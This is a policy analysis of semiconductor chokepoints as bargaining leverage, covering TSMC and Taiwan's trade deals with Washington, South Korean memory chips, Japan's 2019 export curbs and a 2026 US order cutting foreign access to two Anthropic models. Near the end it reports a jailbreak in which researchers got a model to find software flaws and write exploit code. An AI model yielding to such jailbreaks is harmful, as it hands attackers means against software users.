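Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed a more drastic deterrent in "Broken Nest", a 2021 paper in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. They doubted that the United States could rely on threatening a great-power war over Taiwan, and suggested making the island not worth conquering. Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's plants as soon as China invaded, ideally through an automatic system, so that Beijing could not hope Taiwan would change its mind at the last minute. The United States would help evacuate the engineers. The paper's title comes from a Chinese saying that no egg stays whole when the nest is overturned.

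Taiwanese officials replied that destroying the plants would be unnecessary. Chen Ming-tong, head of the National Security Bureau, told legislators in 2022 that TSMC could not make advanced chips without foreign equipment such as ASML's. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had made a similar point on American television that summer. Bloomberg later reported that ASML could disable its machines in Taiwan remotely. When the American congressman Seth Moulton raised the idea of destroying the plants in 2023, Taiwan's defence minister said the armed forces would not tolerate it.

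Under the proposal, Taiwan would promise to destroy its most valuable industry just when its people would most need something to rebuild with. Beijing might well doubt that promise, which is presumably why McKinney and Harris wanted the system to be automatic. They also wrote before the October 2022 controls, when China had more to lose from the plants' destruction. If Beijing now wanted mainly to deprive the Americans of chips, destroying the plants would help it do so.

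### Whether Washington would fight for the plants

The Lowy article argues that the more the world depends on Taiwan for AI, the more reason allies will have to defend it. Before Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Benard and Feith's *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* urged him not to treat the island as one more item to negotiate.

Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that TSMC's investments might draw the United States into a conflict. He argues that guarding chip plants cannot justify fighting a nuclear-armed China in its own neighbourhood, and that the investments may come to look like a large bribe. His argument is about what Americans should do, but it assumes that dependence could influence what they actually do.

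Addison's comparison with oil is flawed because chip plants might take many years to recover from a war, especially if their engineers had left. Kuwait's oil wells burned in 1991 but were producing again fairly soon. Dependence on TSMC therefore gives Washington a strong reason to prevent a war but a weaker one to join it after the plants have stopped. In a blockade, however, the plants would be intact but short of imported fuel, and the US Navy could restore production by getting ships through.

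American arms sales are a rough test of how dependence on Taiwanese chips affects policy. The Trump administration approved the largest weapons packages in the history of US–Taiwan relations, according to interest.co.nz. Yet in June 2026 David Feith, a former National Security Council official, discussed possible delays in arms sales after the Trump–Xi meeting, as Fan (2026) reports in *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*. American demand for Taiwanese chips was rising throughout, so it can't explain the hesitation, which probably reflects relations with Beijing.

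### The trade terms of 2026

Taiwan's bargaining power is easier to test because Taiwan and the United States negotiated directly over chips. They signed a memorandum on investment on 15 January 2026 and reached a wider trade agreement in February. The US Commerce Department's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* and the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* set out the terms.

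| | Taiwan's side | US side |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Removes or reduces 99% of its tariff barriers | Lowers its general rate from 20% to 15%, with some products exempt |
| Chip tariffs | None listed | Duty-free quotas for companies that build US plants |
| Investment | At least $250 billion from companies, plus at least $250 billion in state credit guarantees | Will consider supporting finance for investment in Taiwan |
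| Purchases | Plans to buy $84.8 billion of energy, aircraft and equipment by 2029 | None listed |
| Security | Closer alignment on economic and national security | No defence commitment listed |

The 15% rate is a modest reward for a country with TSMC. Japan and South Korea have the same rate, so Taiwan did no better than other allies on general tariffs. The deal also reduced a tariff that Washington had imposed only the year before.

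The chip quotas are more specific to Taiwan's position. A company building an American plant with a capacity of 100,000 wafers a year can import 250,000 wafers' worth of chips a year without paying the planned chip tariff during the approved construction period, and 150,000 once the plant is finished. This drop in the allowance gives companies a reason to start another plant.

The quota for finished plants also implies a target for local production. A company that makes 100,000 wafers in the United States and imports 150,000 is making 40% of its American supply locally. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that he wanted 40% of Taiwan's supply chain in the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan commits to investing US$250 billion in U.S. chip sector* (2026). The match may be a coincidence, but a company would need to make that share of its American supply locally to avoid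 the tariff entirely.

Taiwan's best result may be Washington's delay in imposing chip tariffs. The United States left chips and servers out of its general tariffs in 2025 because American companies would have borne the cost. In June 2026 Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun was asking Washington to settle quotas and exemptions before it introduced chip tariffs, and said the later they came the better, according to 中央社's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026). In late summer Lutnick was still saying the tariffs were coming. Each month of delay saves Taiwanese companies money, but it also lets Washington threaten the tariffs again in the next negotiation.

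The agreed tariff rate has also been uncertain. The US Supreme Court struck down the reciprocal tariffs on which the deal was based, and Washington turned to Section 301 of its trade law, investigating 16 trading partners for excess manufacturing capacity (應, 2026, *美援引301條款牽動台美關稅 政院：對台美談判結果有信心*). An interim 10% tariff on certain Taiwanese goods followed in July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026). On 26 November the investigators recommended returning to 15%, without adding it to existing duties, which put Taiwan in the lowest tier with Japan and South Korea (郭, 2026, *美301產能調查出爐 對台關稅適用15%不疊加*). Taipei expects a final rate in early 2027, a year after it made its own commitments under the deal public.

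On security, the American fact sheets treat Taiwan's alignment with the United States as a reason for better tariff treatment. They contain no promise of weapons or protection in return for moving production. The two governments may have discussed defence elsewhere, but Taiwan did not get a defence commitment written into the deal where its chips gave it the most leverage.

### TSMC's $265 billion

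TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020, at a cost of $12 billion. It raised the total to $40 billion in 2022, $65 billion in 2024 and $165 billion in March 2025. In July 2026 it added another $100 billion, bringing the commitment to $265 billion, according to the Commerce Department figures in Voice of America (2026).

TSMC received less for these promises over time. The Biden administration gave it a $6.6 billion grant and offered loans. In March 2025, after Trump had threatened tariffs on foreign chips, TSMC pledged another $100 billion and received no new grant. Threatening tariffs was a cheaper way for the American government to seek investment, but it does not explain the whole sum, because TSMC also had good commercial reasons to expand near customers such as Nvidia and Apple.

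It is unclear how much of TSMC's pledged investment counts towards the January agreement. When Taipei announced its $250 billion, Focus Taiwan could not establish whether the figure included TSMC's existing $165 billion. If it did, TSMC alone has now promised more than the full amount. If it covered only new investment, as the American wording suggests, the July addition would meet 40% of it. The memorandum has no deadline, and Cheng said the timing was up to the companies.

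Some executives have been frank about the pressure. At a trade show in Taipei in September 2026, Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, said companies had to think about making things "with Taiwan, not in Taiwan". Tien Wu, chief operating officer of the packaging company ASE, agreed that this was politically right and added, "I don't think we have a choice", according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026).

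### How moving production weakens Taiwan's position

Each TSMC plant in Arizona reduces what the United States would lose if Taiwan stopped supplying chips. Taipei's export controls also could not stop a factory on American soil from supplying American customers during a dispute. Belgium's position weakened similarly when the United States paid extra for Colorado uranium, although Belgium did not have to finance the Colorado mines.

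The process is far from complete. TSMC's first Arizona factory makes 4-nanometre chips and produced its first wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell processors in October 2025. The company makes its newest chips, at 2 nanometres, only in Taiwan. TSMC does not publish Arizona's share of its production of chips at 5 nanometres and below, but the share is probably less than a tenth.

Forecasts for the 2030s differ. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in 2025, before the July 2026 addition, that about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and below would eventually be in Arizona. Taiwan's economy ministry expects about 80% of chips at 5 nanometres and below to come from Taiwan in 2036, leaving 20% for everywhere else. By then most chips in the ministry's category could be 2-nanometre or newer, so its forecast is hard to reconcile with Wei's plan. The American industry association forecast that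 the United States would have almost 30% of world capacity below 10 nanometres by 2032, including plants owned by companies other than TSMC, as reported in the Taipei Times (2025).

American officials want more domestic production than any of these forecasts. Their targets have ranged from 40% to 60%, and Trump has said he expects 50% of chip manufacturing to be in the United States by the end of his term in 2029. Economy minister Kung Ming-hsin said even Lutnick's 40% target would not be met under the January agreement. Hsiao doubts that the Arizona plants will make much difference before the AI competition with China reaches a decisive stage, given labour and water shortages.

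Taiwan also limits what TSMC can make abroad. Officials used to say that foreign plants had to stay at least one generation behind those in Taiwan, but in late 2025 they began describing a stricter two-generation rule, known as N-2. TSMC's newest chips in Taiwan are 2-nanometre, so Arizona's 4-nanometre production, which is two generations behind, complies. Arizona's planned 3-nanometre production is only one generation behind and would have to wait until TSMC was making something newer than 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan.

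The rule guarantees that Taiwan gets each new process before TSMC's plants abroad do, whatever share of production moves there. But it gives Taiwan little leverage over AI companies, because it mostly affects new phone chips. Nvidia does not usually make its AI processors on TSMC's newest process. Blackwell uses a 4-nanometre process that TSMC's Arizona plant already has, and Rubin uses a 3-nanometre one.

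Packaging may be the more important dependence for now. Feith told a forum in Taipei in June 2026 that wafers made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, and dismissed rumours that the United States would no longer need Taiwan within 18 months. But he wanted packaging to move to the United States faster. TSMC's new $100 billion investment includes packaging plants in Arizona.

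Cheng describes all this as an extension of Taiwan's industry, not a relocation. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told the same forum that anyone who believed the United States was hollowing out Taiwan's chip industry had not visited Hsinchu or Tainan in a long time. Both have a point about the health of the industry, but Taiwan's leverage depends on what American buyers could get elsewhere. Taiwan could produce more chips every year and still lose leverage if production in Arizona grew enough to keep the most important customers supplied.

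Lutnick has argued that relocation would make Taiwan safer. In 2025 he proposed that the two countries each make half of the chips Americans need, arguing that the United States could hardly defend Taiwan if it had to get the chips for its weapons from there. Taipei rejected the split. His military point is reasonable, since a country at war needs a supply outside the war zone. But having the means to defend Taiwan does not give Washington the reason to do so that the silicon shield is supposed to provide.

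### The restriction on South Africa

Taiwan has openly used chips to put pressure on another government at least once. South Africa, which recognises Beijing, had told Taiwan to move its representative office out of the capital, Pretoria, and had begun treating it as a trade office. On 23 September 2025 Taiwan's economy ministry, citing national security, announced that exporters would need approval to send 47 kinds of chip-related products to South Africa. The rule was to take effect after 60 days, but Taipei suspended it two days after the announcement to allow talks.

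The threat got South Africa's attention, but South Africa had not publicly reversed its decision on the office when Taipei suspended the rule. South Africa buys few chips directly from Taiwan and could have bought many of them through other countries. Its officials also pointed out that it supplies platinum-group metals that chipmakers use. Its relationship with China mattered far more to it than access to 47 categories of electronics.

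Taiwan could risk this against South Africa because South Africa does not protect it. The same threat against Washington would fail Dylan's test for leverage. Taiwan holds an asset the United States cannot replace soon, but a cut-off might well hurt Taiwan more than the United States, given how much of Taiwan's economy now depends on American AI spending. Taiwan also could not withstand escalation, because the United States is its main arms supplier and the only country likely to defend it. Its position in a confrontation with Washington is weaker than that of the Netherlands and not so different from what it was in 1988, when American pressure ended its nuclear weapons work.

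### Lin's case for an indispensable partner

Taiwan's government has chosen to present itself as useful rather than make threats. Deputy Foreign Minister Francois Wu said at the September trade show, "We use technology to connect with the world, not to control it." On 3 November 2026, Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung made the argument at length in a *Foreign Affairs* article titled "America's AI Ambitions Depend on Taiwan".

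Lin borrows Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's description of AI as a five-layer cake of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Lin argues that the United States needs an advantage in every layer to beat China, and that it needs Taiwan to get one. He had made a similar argument in June in *Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race* (Lin, 2026), which put Taiwan's share at roughly 90% of AI servers and over 90% of advanced chips.

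In part of the article, Lin responds to Trump's frequent claim that Taiwan "stole" the American chip industry. Lin argues that American companies designed the chips while Taiwan learned to make them cheaply and well, and that both countries gained. The dispute affects Taiwan's bargaining position because, if Washington thinks Taiwan took the industry, investment in Arizona looks like repayment and Taiwan can hardly ask for much in return.

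Lin's requests are rather general. According to SETN's summary, he wants the United States to treat Taiwan as a partner on the same team, and democracies to build a secure and trusted supply chain together. The published accounts mention no request for a defence guarantee, a lower tariff or assured access to American AI models. Taiwan also takes part in Pax Silica without being a signatory, a status Lin might have been expected to challenge.

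His restraint is understandable. A minister who said what Taiwan wanted in return for its chips would invite the complaint that it was holding American AI to ransom, and would give Washington another reason to speed up the move to Arizona. But a government that says it will always supply the chips has little to bargain with. The State Department promised nothing in its reply to Voice of America. It praised Taiwan as a democracy and a trading partner, and welcomed TSMC's additional $100 billion investment.

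## South Korea and the memory chips used for AI

On paper, South Korea has obtained more from Washington than either Taiwan or the Netherlands. In November 2025 the United States agreed that South Korea could build nuclear-powered submarines and backed a path to enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, which Washington had resisted since the 1970s. South Korean companies make most of the memory in AI processors, but both governments' public statements suggest that the United States made these concessions in return for money and ships rather than chips.

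### Why AI processors wait for memory

An AI processor can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch the numbers it needs from memory. A language model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 70 gigabytes, and the processor has to read all of it to produce one token (a word or part of a word) for one user. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading the model takes about 21 milliseconds. The H100 can do the arithmetic, roughly two operations per parameter, in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

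Companies reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so that one reading of the model produces a token for each user. But the memory then fills up with working data from every conversation. A faster processor is therefore of limited use without more and faster memory. Nvidia announced a reading speed of about 22 terabytes a second for its Rubin accelerator.

HBM is fast because it has many connections. A standard memory module has 64 data lines, while a stack of HBM4, the current generation, has 2,048. To build a stack, the manufacturer makes wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and grinds them thinner than a human hair. It etches thousands of holes through each chip, fills them with copper, and bonds 8 to 16 chips on top of a base chip that controls the flow of data. TSMC or another packaging company then places the stacks a few millimetres from the processor.

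Bonding the layers is hard to master because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. Samsung makes its own base chips for HBM4, but SK Hynix buys its base chips from TSMC, so part of South Korea's chokepoint depends on Taiwan's.

### Record prices in 2026

Micron estimates that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as the same amount of ordinary DRAM. Memory makers that switch production to HBM therefore make less of everything else. The shortage has spread to the memory in ordinary servers, and DRAM revenue passed $192 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The DRAM figures below are from TrendForce, as reported by 박 (2026) in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, and the HBM shares are from Counterpoint.

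| | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of HBM revenue, second quarter | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| DRAM revenue, third quarter | $55.3 billion | $72.8 billion | $39.8 billion |
| Share of DRAM revenue, third quarter | 28.7% | 37.8% | 20.6% |

Most of the growth came from higher prices. According to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), which summarises a Counterpoint report, DRAM revenue almost quintupled from a year earlier, while the amount of memory shipped grew by only about 4%. HBM revenue nearly doubled, but revenue from ordinary DRAM grew faster, partly because AI agents need more conventional processors, which use ordinary memory. Counterpoint expects most of the large new plants to open only in 2028.

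SK Hynix had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter and long-term agreements with 14 major customers, according to *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand* (Hsiao, 2026). TrendForce forecast that contract prices for all DRAM, including HBM, would rise another 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter, even though long-term agreements cap the price of about half the volume. Customers now worry more about getting the chips than about the price. If South Korea wanted to use memory chips as bargaining leverage, the two years before the new plants open would probably be the best time.

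### Micron as the alternative

South Korea's chokepoint is weaker than the Dutch one mainly because Micron, an American company, already sells high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Nvidia. The United States would need to expand an existing industry to replace South Korean HBM, but it would have to create a new one to replace ASML.

Micron would need to make more than five times as much HBM to replace both Korean companies at their second-quarter shares. It also makes most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan, so the United States would still depend on other allies until Micron's new plants in Idaho and New York were producing in volume.

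SK Hynix's recent trouble with HBM4 gives some idea of how substitution works. Kwon describes a TrendForce finding that problems with the chip's data signals delayed customers' approval. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue fell by eight points and Micron's by three, while Samsung's rose by 12, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). Revenue shares also depend on prices and product cycles, but the business SK Hynix lost went to the other Korean supplier. For 2027, UBS forecasts shares by volume of 41% for Samsung and 39% for SK Hynix, which leaves about a fifth for everyone else.

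An HBM cut-off would also hurt sooner than an EUV cut-off, because every new accelerator needs new memory and production would stop once stocks ran out. South Korea could therefore do more damage than the Netherlands in the first few months, but doing so would give Washington a strong reason to pay for Micron's expansion.

### Seoul's control over chips and know-how

Article 5 of South Korea's Foreign Trade Act lets the trade minister restrict exports when another country puts unfair or discriminatory burdens on Korean trade. An American tariff could plausibly qualify as such a burden.

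A separate 2006 law protects "national core technologies", which include methods for making advanced memory. A company that developed such a technology with state research money needs the government's approval to transfer it abroad. Companies that used no such money have to notify the government, which can stop the transfer. A 2022 law requires approval for a narrower list of strategic technologies, regardless of who paid for the research. In 2017 the government took about five months to approve, with conditions, LG Display's plan for an advanced screen factory in China.

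These laws could slow the move of memory production to the United States, much as Taiwan's N-2 rule limits what TSMC makes in Arizona. So far, South Korean memory makers have moved less production there than TSMC has. SK Hynix broke ground in August 2026 on a $4 billion plant in Indiana, which should begin mass production of HBM in the second half of 2029. The plant will package HBM, so it will still need DRAM chips made elsewhere, most likely in South Korea. No Korean official appears to have publicly threatened to use either kind of control against the United States.

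### Tariffs on memory

American officials have made threats much more freely. *Samsung, SK face new pressure to expand investment in US* (Lee, 2026) reports that in July 2026 they renewed pressure on Samsung and SK Hynix to make more chips in the United States, shortly after the companies announced large investments in South Korea. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that companies producing in the United States would pay no chip duties and that others should expect to pay them. On 4 December President Trump raised the possible rate to 300%, depending on the industry.

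In November the US Trade Representative also complained about South Korea's market power. Its investigation into excess manufacturing capacity cited two Korean companies for holding more than 70% of the DRAM market and 51% of the market for flash memory, which stores data when the power is off. It proposed a tariff of up to 15% on Korean goods, which could rise to 25% if talks failed. 정 (2026) reports in *美, 과잉생산 관세...한국 15% 상한 유지 25% 인상 가능성 열어둬* that the new duty would exclude chips, cars and steel, which fall under separate sector tariffs. Washington would therefore be responding to a chip investment plan with a tariff on other Korean industries.

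President Lee Jae Myung replied that the world had a shortage of chips (Faisal, 2026, *South Korea Pushes Back as US Threatens 25% Tariffs Over Chip Buildout*). Current prices support his claim. The American complaint makes more sense as a worry about the 2030s, because Samsung and SK Hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won (about $300 billion) for new plants in South Korea's southwest. Those plants would also compete with the ones Washington wants in America.

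A tariff on memory itself would be awkward for Washington because, as with Taiwanese chips, American companies would probably pay most of it.

### Permission to run plants in China

Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash in Dalian. By most estimates, the Xi'an plant produces more than a third of Samsung's flash, and Wuxi a similar share of SK Hynix's DRAM. All three plants use American tools, so the October 2022 controls could have stopped them from replacing or upgrading equipment. BIS first gave the companies a one-year waiver. In October 2023 it named them "validated end-users", which gave the plants standing permission to receive American tools.

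BIS announced on 29 August 2025 that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year. President Lee had held his first meeting with Trump four days earlier, and the two governments were still negotiating the details of their trade deal. BIS said it intended to grant licences for what the plants needed to keep running, but not for expansion or upgrades. In December it replaced the standing permission with annual licences for 2026, which let the companies keep operating but required them to reapply each year.

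A dispute over Dalian shows how Washington has used this power. Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, planned to spend about $45 billion on two flash plants in New York State. SK Hynix wanted to expand at Dalian and use the revenue to help finance the New York plants. Lee (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* that Washington had not granted the export licences by December 2026, and that Solidigm scrapped the plants.

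Whether or not SK Hynix meant the two projects as a trade, the large investment it offered in the United States depended on more production in China, and Washington gave up the investment. This is good evidence of how much American officials care about chipmaking in China, and a warning to allies who assume that enough money will buy an exemption from export controls.

The December 2024 controls further limit South Korea's HBM makers by requiring American licences for sales to China. The United States also has about 28,500 troops in the country. Congress has made it harder for a president to reduce that number, and threatening to withdraw troops over memory chips would alarm Japan as well as South Korea. But South Korea still relies on American nuclear weapons to deter North Korea. It could seriously harm the American AI industry, but it would be poorly placed to withstand any American retaliation,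 so it fails Dylan's test on the same point as the Netherlands.

### The terms of November 2025

In July 2025, shortly before an American deadline of 1 August, South Korea promised $350 billion of investment in return for a tariff rate of 15%. The two presidents settled the details at a summit in Gyeongju on 29 October. The White House published the terms two weeks later in its *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025).

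Of the $350 billion, $150 billion was for shipbuilding. The other $200 billion was for projects in fields such as energy, chips and AI, and Seoul would not have to provide more than $20 billion in any year. At that rate the payments would take at least ten years, well beyond Trump's term. South Korea also planned to raise defence spending to 3.5% of GDP, buy $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030 and provide $33 billion of support for US forces in the country.

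In return, the United States lowered its tariffs on Korean cars to 15% and reaffirmed its nuclear protection and the "enduring presence" of its troops. It gave South Korea approval to build nuclear-powered attack submarines and promised to work on ways to find fuel for them. It also backed "the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing.

That last phrase commits Washington to less than it seems to. Public support from a US president was new, but Davenport (2025), in *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*, explains that a 2015 agreement already provided a route to enrichment if a joint commission found a mutually acceptable option. Any enrichment would have to stay at or below 20% uranium-235, far short of the 90% usually used in weapons.

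The terms apply to memory most obviously through tariffs. If the United States imposes chip tariffs, South Korea should get treatment no worse than that in any later deal with an exporter that has at least as much chip trade, which in practice meant Taiwan. The United States decides which deals qualify. The terms do not mention HBM or the Korean plants in China.

### Memory, shipbuilding or money

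Korean officials gave shipbuilding most of the credit for the tariff deal. Finance Minister Koo Yun-cheol said in July that the $150 billion package, which officials had named "Make American Shipbuilding Great Again", "contributed most significantly" to the agreement, according to Baird Maritime's *"Make America Shipbuilding Great Again" package key to reaching trade deal*. South Korea has some of the world's largest shipyards, and the United States is struggling to keep up with China's naval construction. In that respect shipbuilding resembles a chokepoint, though Japan also builds large ships.

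Trump emphasised money, writing that South Korea had agreed to pay $350 billion for lower tariffs. He explained the submarine approval separately, saying that the military alliance was stronger than ever and that he had given permission "based on that" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump gives South Korea approval to build nuclear submarine*). He then announced that South Korea would build the submarine at a Philadelphia shipyard owned by the Korean company Hanwha. The German Marshall Fund's *Seoul's Nuclear Submarine Breakthrough* points out that the yard cannot handle nuclear material. Seoul has said it will build the submarines at home.

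President Lee argued for the submarines as a way to share the military burden. Megerian and Boak (2025) report that he told Trump he wanted to modernise the alliance and spend more on defence, which would reduce the cost to America. Memory chips are not cited as a reason for the submarines in any of these statements.

Politicians may leave out the real reason for a deal, so the timing is useful evidence too. SK Hynix already dominated HBM under President Biden, whose administration stopped short of sharing submarine technology, according to Breaking Defense (2025). In 2025, the president, the tariffs and the size of the Korean offer changed. HBM had also become more valuable, so it may have played a background role. But money and shipbuilding explain the tariff terms well enough without it, and shipbuilding and defence spending are the most likely explanation for the submarines.

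South Korea's ability to build a bomb may also have helped. President Lee's predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, had suggested that the country might need nuclear weapons, and many South Koreans agree. Supporting civil enrichment could be a way to keep such an ally content, but it could equally bring a bomb closer. Former US official Eliot Kang warned in June 2026 that talk of nuclear weapons could complicate the submarine negotiations (Lee 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*).

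### What happened to the promises in 2026

In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise the tariff back to 25% because the National Assembly had not yet passed the law needed for the investments. The Supreme Court ruled against the original tariff the next month. Washington then replaced it with a 12.5% duty connected with forced labour and a proposed top-up of up to 2.5 percentage points (The Korea Times, *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling*, 2026).

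| | Promised in 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General tariff | 15% | 15% proposed, with a threat of 25% |
| Chip tariffs | Terms no worse than a comparable exporter's | Still under threat |
| Submarines | US approval and help with fuel | Korean plan approved, no fuel agreement |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | US support for "the process" | No agreement on a programme |

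Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan said keeping the 15% rate would be "more than a good result" (Lee, 2026, *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity*). Taiwan, Japan, the EU and Switzerland would have the same ceiling, so neither its memory chips nor its $350 billion got South Korea a lower general rate.

The submarine talks have moved slowly. Formal negotiations on the security terms began only in June 2026, according to Park's *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (2026). By September South Korea had told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it wanted to discuss inspection arrangements, and Trump and Lee talked about submarines, enrichment and reprocessing for half an hour in New York, as Sabah's *Güney Kore ve ABD’den kritik görüşme* (2026) reports.

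On 6 November South Korea's arms procurement agency approved a plan to start the nuclear submarine project in 2027 and deploy the first submarine in the late 2030s. The existing nuclear agreement bans military use of American-supplied material, so Seoul wants a separate military agreement like Australia's. The two governments had held one vice-ministerial consultation on it, according to *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026). Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, and Korean analysts expected them to examine any transfer of nuclear technology more closely.

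South Korea is in a better position than it was in 1976, when it had to cancel its reprocessing plant before Washington would discuss the rewards. Because of the yearly limit, most of the $200 billion will still be unpaid when Trump leaves office, so Seoul could slow its payments if the fuel never came. Washington could then raise tariffs, as Trump threatened in January, and it could do that much faster than South Korea could build a submarine.

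### Japan's restrictions on South Korea in 2019

South Korea has also been the target of an ally's chokepoint. In late 2018 its Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan considered a 1965 treaty to have settled such claims. On 4 July 2019 it began requiring a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three materials:

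- hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans chips
- certain photoresists, including those for EUV
- fluorinated polyimide, used in flexible screens

In August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of trusted export destinations. Japan said it was worried about South Korean export controls, but most observers saw the removal as a response to the court rulings.

In the first five months of 2019, Japan supplied over 90% of South Korea's imports of photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, and about 44% of its hydrogen fluoride imports. Japanese shipments of hydrogen fluoride stopped in August, but neither Samsung nor SK Hynix had to halt production. They had stocks, Japan soon approved some shipments, and the companies looked for other suppliers. Samsung reportedly bought photoresist from a Belgian joint venture of the Japanese company JSR, which Japan's export licensing did not cover.

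The Korean government put money into local substitutes. Soulbrain expanded its production of high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride, and SK Materials began making the gas form in 2020. Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell below 15% by 2021, and Japanese producers lost business that they have struggled to win back. Photoresist was harder to replace, and Japan still supplied more than three-quarters of South Korea's imports. Japan had eased its photoresist rule in December 2019, so the dispute did not show what a long cut-off of photoresist would have done.

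Seoul also escalated. It took Japan off its own list of trusted destinations, complained to the World Trade Organization and announced it would leave an intelligence-sharing pact with Japan. Korean consumers boycotted Japanese beer, cars and clothes. The United States, which wanted its two allies to share intelligence on North Korea, pressed Seoul to stay in the pact, and Seoul suspended its withdrawal in November 2019, hours before it was due to take effect.

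The restrictions lasted until March 2023. President Yoon, who wanted closer relations with Japan, proposed that a South Korean foundation, rather than the Japanese companies, compensate the victims. Japan then lifted the licence requirements, South Korea withdrew its complaint, and Japan restored South Korea to its trusted list that July. Japan got much of what it wanted on compensation, but only after almost four years and a change of government in South Korea. The restrictions gave Yoon something to ask for in return, though he settled mainly because of North Korea and the alliance with the United States.

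## The US suspension of foreign access to two frontier models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most advanced models, and customers worldwide lost access the same evening. When Japan restricted chip materials in 2019, South Korean companies used up their stocks while they looked for other suppliers, but nobody can stockpile access to an AI model that runs on someone else's computers.

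The order lasted 18 days. During that time the Netherlands and the European Commission joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply chain group, and neither publicly made its signature conditional on regaining access to the models.

### Release, order and shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Earlier that month, the EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

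The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

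The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company privately that a particular export needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against supplying military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground is a poor fit for cutting off civilian users such as a British hospital.

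The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the new position a stretch, because a user sees only the model's answers, not its weights. Even the AI Diffusion Rule had claimed authority only over weights. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to.

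The security concern was a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions unconfirmed, anonymous reports that officials feared a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the jailbreak.

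Allies may not have been the target. The administration had reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) finds it plausible that officials wanted to block the model for Americans too and used export law because it was available. If so, allies lost access as a side effect of a dispute between Washington and an American company, and had no part in settling it.

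### Reactions in Europe, Britain and Asia

French politicians reacted most dramatically. Gabriel Attal, a presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Former prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). In the Netherlands, Geert Wilders joined the calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing infrastructure under a country's own control. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, opposed building on technology that a foreign government could switch off overnight, but she thought Europe was better off without these two models because of the cybersecurity risks.

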